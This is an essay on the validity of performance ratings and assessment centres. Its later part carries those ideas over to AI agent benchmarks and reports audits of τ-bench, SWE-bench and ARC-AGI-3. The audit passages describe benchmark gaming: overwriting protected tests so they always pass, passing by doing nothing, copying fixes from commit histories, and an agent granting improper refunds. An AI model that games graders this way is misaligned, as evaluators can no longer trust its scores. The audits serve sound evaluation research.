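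The Navy's previous form had a single "Leadership" dimension, but the officers' piles separated leading people, leading change, and coaching. The piles also produced a dimension called "Displaying Organizational Savvy", which covers knowing the regulations, respecting the chain of command and understanding how policies serve the mission. Hedge and colleagues doubt that an ordinary job analysis would have found this dimension. But asking what separates good officers from bad ones misses any ability that every officer has. McClelland's interviews had the same limitation.

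Another 21 officers supplied 161 critical incidents for the anchors. The researchers summarised these in 27 statements, with a high, a middle and a low one for each dimension, whereas Smith and Kendall had printed the incidents they collected. When 11 other officers sorted the statements by dimension and level, more than 99% of the placements were as intended.

Hedge and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories are central to how officers understand supervision. They may be right, but the statements were also easy to sort. For coaching, the high statement describes "highly useful guidance", the middle one describes advice that may sometimes be wrong, and the low one describes "very little interest" in subordinates' growth. A civilian could probably put those in order. The exercise also involved no ratings of real supervisors, so it doesn't show that the form works.

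### Halo and leniency

For decades, psychologists judged rating forms mainly by whether they reduced certain errors. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the best-known error, halo, to Edward Thorndike's research of 1920. Halo is a rater's failure to distinguish between aspects of someone's performance that could vary separately, usually because a general impression of the person influences every rating. Leniency is a tendency to give higher ratings than the performance deserves, and severity is the opposite. Central tendency is a reluctance to use either end of the scale.

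Nisbett and Wilson, whose work Saal and colleagues discuss, distinguished two versions of halo. In the weak version, raters rely on a general impression when they have little or ambiguous information. In the strong version, the impression changes their ratings even of qualities they have seen clearly. Anchors should help more with the weak version, because they reduce ambiguity about what each quality means. A clearer definition would not help a rater who has watched a nurse organise a ward badly and still calls her organised because she is kind.

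Measuring these errors was difficult. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four measures of halo and three of leniency. The most common test for leniency compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This makes sense only if the average employee belongs at the midpoint, but employers select and train people so that the average employee is better than that.

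Measures of halo have a similar problem. Most treat high correlations between dimensions, or a small spread in the ratings one nurse receives, as errors. But if good nurses are good at most things, an accurate rater will produce both. Researchers can't tell halo from real consistency without independent knowledge of how the nurses perform.

### Do anchors improve ratings?

An early review by Schwab and colleagues (1975) found little support for the claim that anchored scales were more reliable or less prone to halo and leniency. In *Performance Rating* (1980), Landy and Farr thought format made so little difference that they proposed a moratorium on research into it. Jacobs, Kafry and Zedeck's *Expectations of Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1980) also found no consistent statistical advantage, but suggested the scales might still be worth having for other reasons, such as giving employees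 useful feedback and making managers decide what good work looks like.

Later results from industry were no better. In samples of 74 technicians in the United States and 145 in Australia and New Zealand, anchored scales did not outperform global ratings on any of the properties compared, including halo, the spread of ratings and their stability over time. The global ratings had slightly higher criterion validity and generally lower correlations between scales. Since a BARS takes several groups of experts to build and a global rating takes almost no work, an employer would need a reason other than rating quality to use a BARS.

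Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, argue that psychologists gave up too early. Much of the evidence against anchors relied on leniency and halo as signs of bad ratings, but these are only weakly related to accuracy, and ratings with more of these "errors" are sometimes more accurate. I think this justifies discounting many of the older comparisons, but it doesn't explain the results for the technicians, where the anchored scales also did no better on stability and criterion validity.

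Ratings of managers by the people they work with often fail to distinguish one competency from another. In earlier research on two popular forms, the dimensions accounted for only 7% of the variance in ratings. Hoffman and colleagues tested a simpler kind of anchor on managers in an executive MBA programme, whose supervisors and subordinates rated them. The new form added a definition of each dimension and examples of effective and ineffective performance, without tying the examples to particular points on the scale.

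Coworkers rated 131 managers on the old form in 2004 and 2005, and 190 others on the new one from 2006 to 2008. On the seven dimensions common to both forms, the share of variance due to the dimensions rose from 19% to 31%, and the share due to error fell from 50% to 40%. The average correlation between dimensions fell from .58 to .40. Raters evidently distinguished more between the competencies on the new form. However, the two groups of managers were rated in different years, and the redesign changed other parts of the form, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

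*Performance Appraisal of Behavior-Based Competencies* (Catano, Darr and Campbell, 2007) also reported favourable results, concluding that an appraisal system for promotions in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police produced reliable and valid ratings. This evidence concerns the whole system, so it supports using behavioural competencies in a carefully run process more than it supports the anchors themselves.

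### Training raters to share a standard

Raters can also be trained to agree on what a 6 means. Early training programmes warned them about halo and leniency errors. According to *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984), this reduced these errors but had virtually no effect on accuracy. In frame-of-reference training, raters instead learn what the dimensions mean and which behaviour deserves which rating, then practise on examples and compare their ratings with the correct ones.

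The "correct" ratings come from experts who study videotaped performances. Researchers can measure a rater's accuracy against these in more than one way. Suppose experts give three managers 3, 4 and 5, and a rater gives them 5, 6 and 7. The rater's scores correlate perfectly with the experts' but are each two points too high. This rater is very lenient but would still pick the right manager for promotion.

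Pulakos used both a correlation and a distance measure in an experiment with 144 students, who rated videotaped managers talking to a problem subordinate. Half the students used a BARS. The other half used behavioural observation scales, on which raters report how often they saw each behaviour without judging how good it was. In each half, a third received frame-of-reference training, a third learned to memorise and count the listed behaviours, and a third did an unrelated role-play.

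Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings with the BARS, followed by training in counting and then the role-play. With the observation scales, only training in counting helped. The best training therefore depends on whether raters have to judge performance against a standard or count behaviours.

Hoffman and colleagues ran a similar experiment to test whether examples on the form could replace the training. They randomly assigned 151 students to a form with examples of effective and ineffective performance, a plain form without them, or the plain form plus frame-of-reference training. Ratings made with the examples were more accurate than those made with the plain form alone, and about as accurate as those made after training. All the forms included definitions and checklists of behaviours, so the examples probably made the difference. This is better evidence for anchors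 than the MBA study, although students rating two videotapes have an easier task than a supervisor recalling a year of someone's work. Supervisors also see each employee in different situations, which can affect ratings, as the next section explains.

### When scales move to another hospital

Building a BARS is expensive, so employers are tempted to borrow one. Borman and Vallon (1974), in *A View of What Can Happen...*, tested what happens when they do. Pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rated 24 groups of their nurses, using both Smith and Kendall's scales, which other nurses had developed elsewhere, and a simpler format with numbers as anchors. Borman and Vallon counterbalanced the order of the two formats so that it would not favour either.

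Smith and Kendall's scales did slightly better on agreement between raters and on supervisors' confidence in their ratings, but the simpler format produced significantly less leniency, and supervisors using it distinguished better between nurses.

It isn't clear which format was better. Less leniency means lower ratings, but without an independent measure of the nurses' performance, nobody can say that the lower ratings were more accurate. Confidence is also weak evidence, since a detailed form may make people feel sure whether or not they are right. The difference in how well supervisors distinguished between nurses matters more, because a hospital deciding whom to promote gains little from a form on which everyone scores about the same. But some of the extra spread in ratings on the simpler format could have been noise, since raters agreed slightly less when they used it.

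Borman and Vallon offered two explanations for the anchored scales' weaknesses. The supervisors had not helped develop the scales, so they may not have understood the distinctions or cared about them as the original head nurses did. Some anchors may also have been inappropriate for the new hospitals. For example, an anchor about how a nurse delegates to an aide is hard to use on a ward without aides.

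The study couldn't separate these explanations, because both applied to the same supervisors. A hospital could separate them by having half its supervisors build a scale and the other half use it without having helped. The anchors would suit the wards equally well in both groups, so any difference in the ratings would come from taking part. To test the other explanation, the hospital could compare ratings on a borrowed scale with ratings on a version in which only the unsuitable anchors had been replaced, using supervisors who had helped build neither.

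Later research gives some support to a version of the first explanation. In *Cognitive categories of raters and rating accuracy*, 125 nurses from three hospitals described the categories they used to think about performance and then rated a videotaped nurse. Their accuracy was related to how well their own categories matched the dimensions on the form. Taking part in development may help because it produces a form in the raters' own terms. If so, a newcomer who already thinks in those terms would rate accurately without having taken part.

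That is encouraging for the Navy, where not every rater could take part. The four groups that Hedge and colleagues describe total 110 officers, so almost every supervisor who used the form would have had no part in building it. Its dimensions might still suit them if officers across the fleet think about supervision in similar ways.

Scales can also keep some of their quality when they move between similar workplaces. Sheridan, Fairchild and Kaas (1983), in *Assessing the job performance of nursing home staff*, developed anchored scales with employees of four nursing homes and checked them in ten, at least six of which had no part in developing them. Two independent evaluations of the same employees agreed to a statistically significant degree. Agreement between raters also held up in Borman and Vallon's hospitals, so this result doesn't rule out the problems they found with leniency and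 with telling nurses apart.

An employer that borrows a scale can at least repeat the retranslation with its own staff before using it. If only 9 of 20 local supervisors sort an anchor into the intended dimension, or if they disagree about how good the behaviour is, the employer should drop the anchor, however well it worked in the hospital where it was written. Repeating the retranslation would also make sense when someone applies an anchored rubric for AI agents to work it wasn't written for.

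## Assessment centres: do ratings follow the competency or the exercise?

Supervisors often see the people they rate in different circumstances. If one nurse has had a quiet month and another has worked through a flu outbreak, their ratings may partly reflect that difference. An assessment centre is a procedure that avoids this by putting every candidate through the same job simulations, called exercises. A candidate for promotion might calm an angry subordinate played by an actor, deal with a full inbox and discuss a budget with other candidates. Trained assessors take notes and, after each exercise, rate the candidate on several dimensions, such as leadership and problem-solving.

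Assessors rate most dimensions, such as leadership, in more than one exercise. Employers commonly average a candidate's leadership ratings across the exercises and treat the average as a measure of how good a leader the candidate is. This makes sense only if the leadership ratings from different exercises have something in common that they don't share with the other ratings.

### The pattern Sackett and Dreher found

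Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod procedure can test whether ratings follow the competency or the exercise. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* explains that researchers treat the dimensions (competencies) as the traits and the exercises as the methods. If ratings follow the competency, leadership ratings from the role-play should correlate more strongly with leadership ratings from the group discussion than with problem-solving ratings from the role-play.

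In 1982, Sackett and Dreher examined ratings from three centres using factor analysis, which groups together ratings that tend to be high or low for the same people. The ratings from each exercise grouped together, whichever dimension they were meant to measure. Psychologists call this an exercise effect. If the ratings had followed the dimensions, all the leadership ratings would have formed one group and all the problem-solving ratings another.

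Critics objected that the analysis was inappropriate and that the three centres were unrepresentative. A follow-up paper, *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings*, found the same pattern in two new data sets and in three studies by other researchers. The pattern has since become one of the most commonly reported findings about assessment centres, according to *Task-Based Assessment Centres and Work Outcomes*.

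### Promotion in the UK police

*Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022) analysed ratings of 2,917 police officers in the United Kingdom who were candidates for promotion, at ranks from constable to superintendent. The officers came from ten samples, and those in each sample completed two to four exercises, which included interviews, presentations, role-plays and an electronic inbox. Assessors rated 11 dimensions, such as decisiveness, influence and belief in self, from 1 to 5. The designers had grouped these dimensions into four categories: motivation, problem-solving, presence and leadership.

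Poor design probably doesn't explain the results. The exercises and dimensions came from job analyses, and assessors had examples of better and worse performance for each exercise. They trained for a day on each exercise, rating a mock candidate and comparing their ratings. Two assessors watched each exercise except the inbox and agreed on the ratings. No assessor rated anyone they knew, and no candidate met the same assessor twice.

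Jackson and colleagues used generalizability theory, which divides the differences among candidates' scores into parts with different causes. The researcher then decides which parts the score is meant to capture and treats the rest as error. The generalizability coefficient is

G = wanted variance / (wanted variance + error variance)

It is a form of reliability, but the researcher must specify what would count as repeating the measurement. If a leadership score is supposed to hold in any situation, a repetition would use new exercises, and differences between exercises count as error. If the score only describes how well candidates handle these particular exercises, a repetition would use the same ones, and those differences are part of what the employer wants to know.

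An example with invented shares shows how much this matters:

| Source of variance | What it means | Share (%) | Dimension reading | Exercise reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | Some candidates do better throughout | 40 | wanted | wanted |
| Dimension | Some are better at, say, leadership in every exercise | 3 | wanted | error |
| Exercise | Some are better in, say, the role-play on every dimension | 30 | error | wanted |
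| Dimension within exercise | Some show more leadership in the role-play, but not elsewhere | 12 | error | wanted |
| Residual | Everything else, including chance | 15 | error | error |

The same ratings give a different G under each reading. On the dimension reading, the wanted variance is 40 + 3 out of a total of 100, so G is .43. On the exercise reading, it is 40 + 30 + 12, so G is .82.

In the police data, the mean coefficient was .38 on the dimension reading and .91 on the exercise reading. A common rule of thumb requires at least .80. These means cover scores averaged within each dimension, within each exercise, and overall. For the dimension averages alone, the medians were .38 and .81, a fairer comparison for an employer that reports a score for each competency.

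The .38 also overstates the dimensions' contribution, because general performance accounts for nearly all of it. In one sample of 164 inspectors, general performance made up 32.5% of the variance in dimension averages, exercises 45.9%, and the dimensions only 1.5%. Jackson and colleagues found that counting the dimensions as wanted variance, in addition to general and exercise performance, never raised a coefficient by more than .01.

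Candidates often receive feedback as a profile, such as "stronger on leadership than on problem-solving". A profile depends on differences between one person's scores, so general performance cancels out. If assessors rate both dimensions in the same exercises, the exercise effect cancels out too. In the invented example, that leaves 3 points of wanted variance and 27 of error (12 + 15), so the difference between two dimension scores has a reliability of 3/30, or .10. The same calculation for the inspectors gives about .07. A candidate could therefore work on a weakness that would disappear with a different set of exercises.

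Adding exercises would make the scores more reliable but would not improve the profile much. Averaging over more exercises shrinks every part of the variance that depends on the exercise. Suppose the invented shares come from a centre with three exercises. It would need 16 to reach a reliability of .80 on the dimension reading, because the 57 points of error would fall to 57 × 3/16, or about 10.7, and 43/53.7 is .80. But 40 of the 43 wanted points would still be general performance. Few employers would run that many exercises. In a survey of South African organisations that Jackson and colleagues cite, about nine in ten used five or fewer.

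### Are the assessors to blame?

The exercise effect could be a halo effect that arises separately in each exercise. Jackson and colleagues could not test this directly because they didn't know which assessors had rated which candidates.

Putka and Hoffman (2013), in *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects*, separated these sources of variance in the ratings of 633 candidates for promotion to first-line supervisor in a single organisation. A different pair of assessors watched each exercise and recorded their ratings before discussing them. Of the variance among candidates in these ratings, 17.2% came from general performance, 1.1% from dimensions, 35.2% from exercises and 23.4% from dimensions within exercises. The remaining 23% or so came from chance and disagreement between assessors.

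These shares also determine how strongly ratings should correlate, because two ratings correlate to the extent that they share sources of variance. Two leadership ratings from different exercises share general performance and the dimension, so they should correlate at about .18 (.172 + .011). A leadership rating and a problem-solving rating from different exercises share only general performance, so they should correlate at about .17. Sharing a dimension therefore raises the correlation by only about .01. A leadership rating and a problem-solving rating from the same exercise should correlate at about .52, even if they come from different assessors.

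So the exercise effect reflects agreement between assessors. Two assessors watching the same role-play could agree because they shared an overall impression of the candidate, but the 23.4% for dimensions within exercises suggests that they also distinguished between dimensions. They agreed, for example, that a candidate showed more leadership than problem-solving in the role-play, but that difference didn't recur in the next exercise.

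An experiment by Lievens, described by Lance, Lambert and colleagues (2004) in *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components*, also suggests that assessors rate accurately. When Lievens had candidates perform consistently across exercises but differently across dimensions, the assessors' ratings showed that pattern. When candidates instead did well in some exercises and badly in others, with little difference between dimensions, the ratings showed that. Assessors can evidently detect stable dimensions when they exist. *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To* (2008) concludes that candidates' behaviour really does vary from exercise to exercise. This is part of a long debate about how consistent people are across situations, which also arises with personality traits.

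### The case for dimensions

Some researchers have found that ratings reflect dimensions as well as exercises. Arthur and colleagues (2000) reported this for one centre. Lievens and Conway (2001) reanalysed 34 sets of ratings and found that dimensions and exercises each accounted for 34% of the variance on average.

Lance and colleagues, who included both Lievens and Conway, traced the 34% to the statistical model. That model assumed that how well someone does in one exercise is unrelated to how well they do in another, apart from the dimensions. Suppose a dimension really accounts for 14% of the variance in each rating and the exercise for 50%, and performance in two exercises correlates at .40. Two ratings of that dimension from different exercises would then correlate at

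.14 + (.50 × .40) = .34

The .20 comes from the link between the exercises. The model doesn't include this link, so it counts the whole .34 as dimension variance.

Lance and colleagues fitted a model that allows exercises to correlate to the same data and five more data sets. The model produced usable results for 20 data sets, where dimensions explained an average of 14% of the variance and exercises 52%. Models without that correlation gave 27% for dimensions and 36% for exercises on the same 20 data sets.

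However, the 14% comes from a model with a single factor for all dimensions, so it reflects only general performance, not separate dimensions. Lance and colleagues also tried models with separate dimensions, but these gave admissible results in only two of 39 data sets. One of the two came from Arthur and colleagues' centre, where dimensions still accounted for 51% of the variance and exercises for 21%. That centre looks like a genuine exception. Lance and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not know which model was true for data from real centres.

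*Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) cites a simulation by Lance and others in which the single-factor model often seemed best even when the researchers had generated the data from separate dimensions. The model with separate dimensions often failed to produce a solution even when it was the true one. Its failure with real data is therefore weak evidence against dimensions.

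Hoffman and colleagues think the usual dimensions are too narrow. Leadership and persuasiveness, for example, overlap too much to be treated as separate attributes. They grouped such dimensions into broader ones, such as interpersonal skills and administrative skills, and tested the groupings in four centres with 88 to 1,075 participants. In all four, a model with broad dimensions, exercises and general performance fitted better than one without the broad dimensions. On average, the broad dimensions accounted for 13% of the variance in ratings, general performance for 14% and exercises for 41%.

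The broad dimensions also helped to predict outcomes at the two centres where Hoffman and colleagues had suitable data. At a utility company, they explained an extra 6% of the variance in managers' salary growth over four years. This evidence is weak because the sample had only 88 managers and the full set of predictors was not statistically significant. Only the "leadership" factor correlated with salary growth (.26), and it probably did not measure leadership as most people understand the word, since ratings of confrontation skills loaded positively on it and ratings of leadership itself loaded negatively.

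The second centre, at a beverage company, had 359 applicants and ratings from their supervisors. Broad dimensions again improved the prediction, and a communication factor correlated at .22 with one measure of performance. Interpersonal skills were negatively related to the same measure, which Hoffman and colleagues could not explain.

Jackson and colleagues object that grouping dimensions makes little sense if nobody has shown that the original dimensions measure separate things. The extra prediction might then come from some other structure in the ratings. The police data provide a more direct test, because the designers built the four broad categories into the centre from the beginning. These categories accounted for at most 1.3% of the variance in dimension averages in any sample. This shows that planning for broad dimensions in advance isn't enough to produce them, though it doesn't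 prove that they fail everywhere.

Kuncel and Sackett (2014) offer a different defence in *Resolving the Assessment Center Construct Validity Problem (as We Know It)*. They argue that the ratings made after each exercise are only an intermediate step, and that researchers should judge the overall rating for each dimension. This is reasonable, since employers use the overall ratings. Averaging ratings across exercises reduces the exercise effect, but it mainly increases the share of variance due to general performance. In Putka and Hoffman's data, dimensions accounted for only 2.1% of the variance in the averaged scores, and general performance accounted for 33.7%.

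*Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (2024) argues that generalizability studies have settled the dispute against dimensions. These studies are better evidence than the earlier factor analyses because they estimate each source of variance separately, including the dimensions' share even when it is tiny. "Settled" still seems too strong, given the results from Arthur and colleagues' centre and the small number of organisations studied this way. But an employer that claims its own centre measures stable competencies should now have to show evidence for the claim.

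### Why the centres still predict job performance

*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined 107 validity coefficients from 50 studies and found a mean of .37 after statistical corrections. The coefficients were higher when the outcome was a rating of someone's potential, and lower when the centre was used for promotion. Assessment centres would be useful to employers even if the mean were somewhat lower.

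This is possible because the scores contain plenty of reliable variance unrelated to the dimensions. An exercise is a sample of the job in Wernimont and Campbell's sense. An officer who handles an angry subordinate well in a role-play will probably handle a real one well, whether the assessor recorded it as leadership, influence or decisiveness.

General performance may help too. Lance and colleagues suggest that it reflects stable qualities that are useful in most jobs, such as cognitive ability, conscientiousness and experience. The evidence for general performance is weaker. At the beverage company, performance in one group discussion correlated with supervisors' ratings, though weakly (.16 and .18 on two measures), while general performance did not. Earlier studies that separated the two also found stronger support for exercises than for general performance.

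An employer can therefore be right to base promotions on the overall score and still be wrong to tell unsuccessful candidates that they lack decisiveness.

### Rating several dimensions across several simulated tasks

The same problem could affect any evaluation with this design, including one in which an LLM judge rates AI agents on planning, communication and care across a flight rebooking, a baggage claim and a strike. The police percentages describe differences among officers and may not hold for agents, so an evaluator has to estimate them again from ratings of every dimension in several tasks. If each dimension is rated in only one task, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the dimension from the effect of the task, and a "planning" score from the rebooking task might only reflect how well the agent rebooks flights.

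Before looking at the data, the evaluator should also decide what the scores are supposed to generalise to. An airline that only wants the agent to do these three jobs can use the exercise reading and report a score for each job. A developer who claims that an agent plans well in general needs the dimension reading. It would be a mistake to support that claim with the .91 kind of reliability, even if the judge applied the rubric carefully.

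Agents make some of the remaining problems easier to study. An evaluator can run the same agent on the same task many times to see how much of the residual is variation between attempts. An evaluator could also use several judges, and have different ones rate different tasks, to see how much comes from the judge. Running sixteen tasks also costs much less with software than with police officers and actors. The AgentHabit behaviour scales, discussed later, provide evidence on whether agents behave consistently across tasks.

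If the dimension share is tiny, the evaluator can drop the dimensions. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Assessors can score each exercise on a list of about ten things the candidate has to do in it, or the designers can treat each exercise as a measure of one role, such as leading a team. For the rebooking task, a list might include checking the fare rules, offering flights that exist and waiting for the customer's choice before changing the ticket. A low score on one of these items would show the developer which step to fix, which a low score for "planning" would not.

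## Agent benchmarks scored by task success: τ-bench, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent completed each task, so evaluators don't have to rate dimensions such as planning and communication separately. The results still have to be valid, and recent audits have found many misleading passes and fails.

### From a conversation to a pass

τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. One airline customer, for example, wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, or to cancel and rebook if the airline won't allow the change. The agent has a policy document, which says that nobody can change a basic economy ticket, and tools for looking up and altering bookings.

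As in the earlier rebooking example, a program compares the airline's database with the end state in the benchmark's answer key when the conversation ends. On some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's messages contain particular text. Nothing else in the trajectory affects the score, so a rude agent and a polite one can get the same score.

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers often report pass^k, the probability of passing the same task k times in a row. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

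C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that passes 8 of 10 attempts has a pass rate of .80, but its pass^5 is only 56/252, or about .22.

The program mainly checks the database, so the actions that change it largely decide the score. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared agents' trajectories with successful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in the number of database-changing actions cut the odds of a pass by 96%, compared with 19% for lookups. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that safeguards should concentrate on actions that make changes. That is sensible, but the result partly follows from the scoring rule, since an extra lookup can't alter the final database.

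### The agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that an agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The empty-response agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

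In τ-bench's airline set, 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) are impossible requests, which makes overall scores hard to interpret. An agent that passes 30 tasks scores 60%, but if those include all 19 impossible requests, it passed only 11 of the 31 tasks that required it to do something, or 35%. Reporting the two groups separately would make the difference obvious.

Zhu and colleagues propose two conditions for any agent benchmark. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the agent passes if and only if it solved the task. A benchmark that violates either condition can pass agents that lack the capability or fail agents that have it.

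They use the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity, because it passes without knowing any ticket rules, but they also list it under the checks for outcome validity. The right description depends on the task. If the task was to leave the booking alone, the agent did it, and the task was too easy. If the task was to tell the customer why the airline can't change the ticket, the agent failed and the scoring program wrongly passed it.

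Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues checked, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, scores could be too low because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and made one leading agent's score there 28 percentage points too low.

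### Repairs to τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues found mistakes in the answer keys. In one retail task, the agent is expected to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the agent is expected to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight without first making the change or cancellation that the policy requires. They corrected both sets of tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified.

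*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those figures imply that the models' average pass^5 on the excluded tasks was only about 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would roughly double the score, even if the tasks were merely hard. Kirgis and colleagues started by looking for tasks with very low success rates, especially ones on which better models did worse. But LLM judges then reviewed the trajectories without access to the pass/fail results, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Princeton University's agent leaderboard now bases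 its main results on a similar set of 26 airline tasks, and its *Benchmark* page gives much the same reasons for dropping the other 24.

Sierra has since repaired the official version. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, from March 2026, describes corrections to expected actions and ambiguous instructions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits, and tighter evaluation criteria. It doesn't report how a do-nothing agent would score on the repaired tasks. Even with corrected answer keys, such an agent could still pass tasks in which the airline has to refuse a request, because the correct end state is an unchanged database. The task generator that Sierra introduced with an earlier version, τ²-bench, avoids this problem because every task it creates requires a measurable change to the simulated environment.

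Even when the answer key is correct, a pass may be weak evidence of how an agent would handle real customers. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the remaining airline tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. This difference would matter to an airline whose customers often argue, but detecting it requires a person or an LLM judge to read the trajectories. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the LLM judge's labels against human ones.

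### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real software. Each task comes from a public project in which someone reported a problem and a programmer solved it. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and its own fix has to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems in 2024 and published the 500 they considered sound as SWE-bench Verified.

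OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a fix that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, but the description mentions only one of them.

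The 59.4% applies to the 138 difficult problems, so it represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no agent could pass those legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, so further gains could easily come from something other than better programming.

The audit could not show how often tests are too weak, because it covered only problems that o3 tended to fail. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. In their view, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong because the tests are insufficient.

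### Problems seen in training

Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, which uses code from the Django web framework, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that its training data included the release notes or later code.

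OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks. All three models had very likely seen some of the problems before, but the test didn't measure how much this raised their scores.

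Overly strict tests reduce what Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity, and memorised solutions reduce what they call task validity. The two faults also make each other worse. If the tests require an arbitrary name, a model that has memorised the name has an advantage over a model that programs better but hasn't.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731), and teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The audit also found tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

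The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain others. Copying is another possibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. (The next section explains how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores agents that cheat.)

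### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The games are new and mostly private, so memorised solutions are less of a concern. The dispute about ARC-AGI-3 is over the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

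In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter instead keeps the private reasoning and summarises the older parts of a long conversation.

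The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than how much it reasoned before each move. With reasoning effort set to "low", Astra scored 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI defends the higher scores by saying that it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and sells them that way. Without that reasoning, the model has to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI restored the two settings for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. One could add that the people who set the human baseline remembered their own thoughts between moves.

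ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical, arguing that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI is selling a model. TNW also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

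Both figures depend on the harness as well as the model. Even the Standard harness requires models to keep notes, and some may be better trained for that than others. The test may therefore be harder for one model than for another even when both use the same harness, which is again the problem of measurement invariance. The 62.7% is the right figure for ranking Astra against models tested in the same way. The 99.9% is better evidence that Astra can learn these games, because the memory the Provider Adapter preserves comes from the model's own play and contains no outside solutions.

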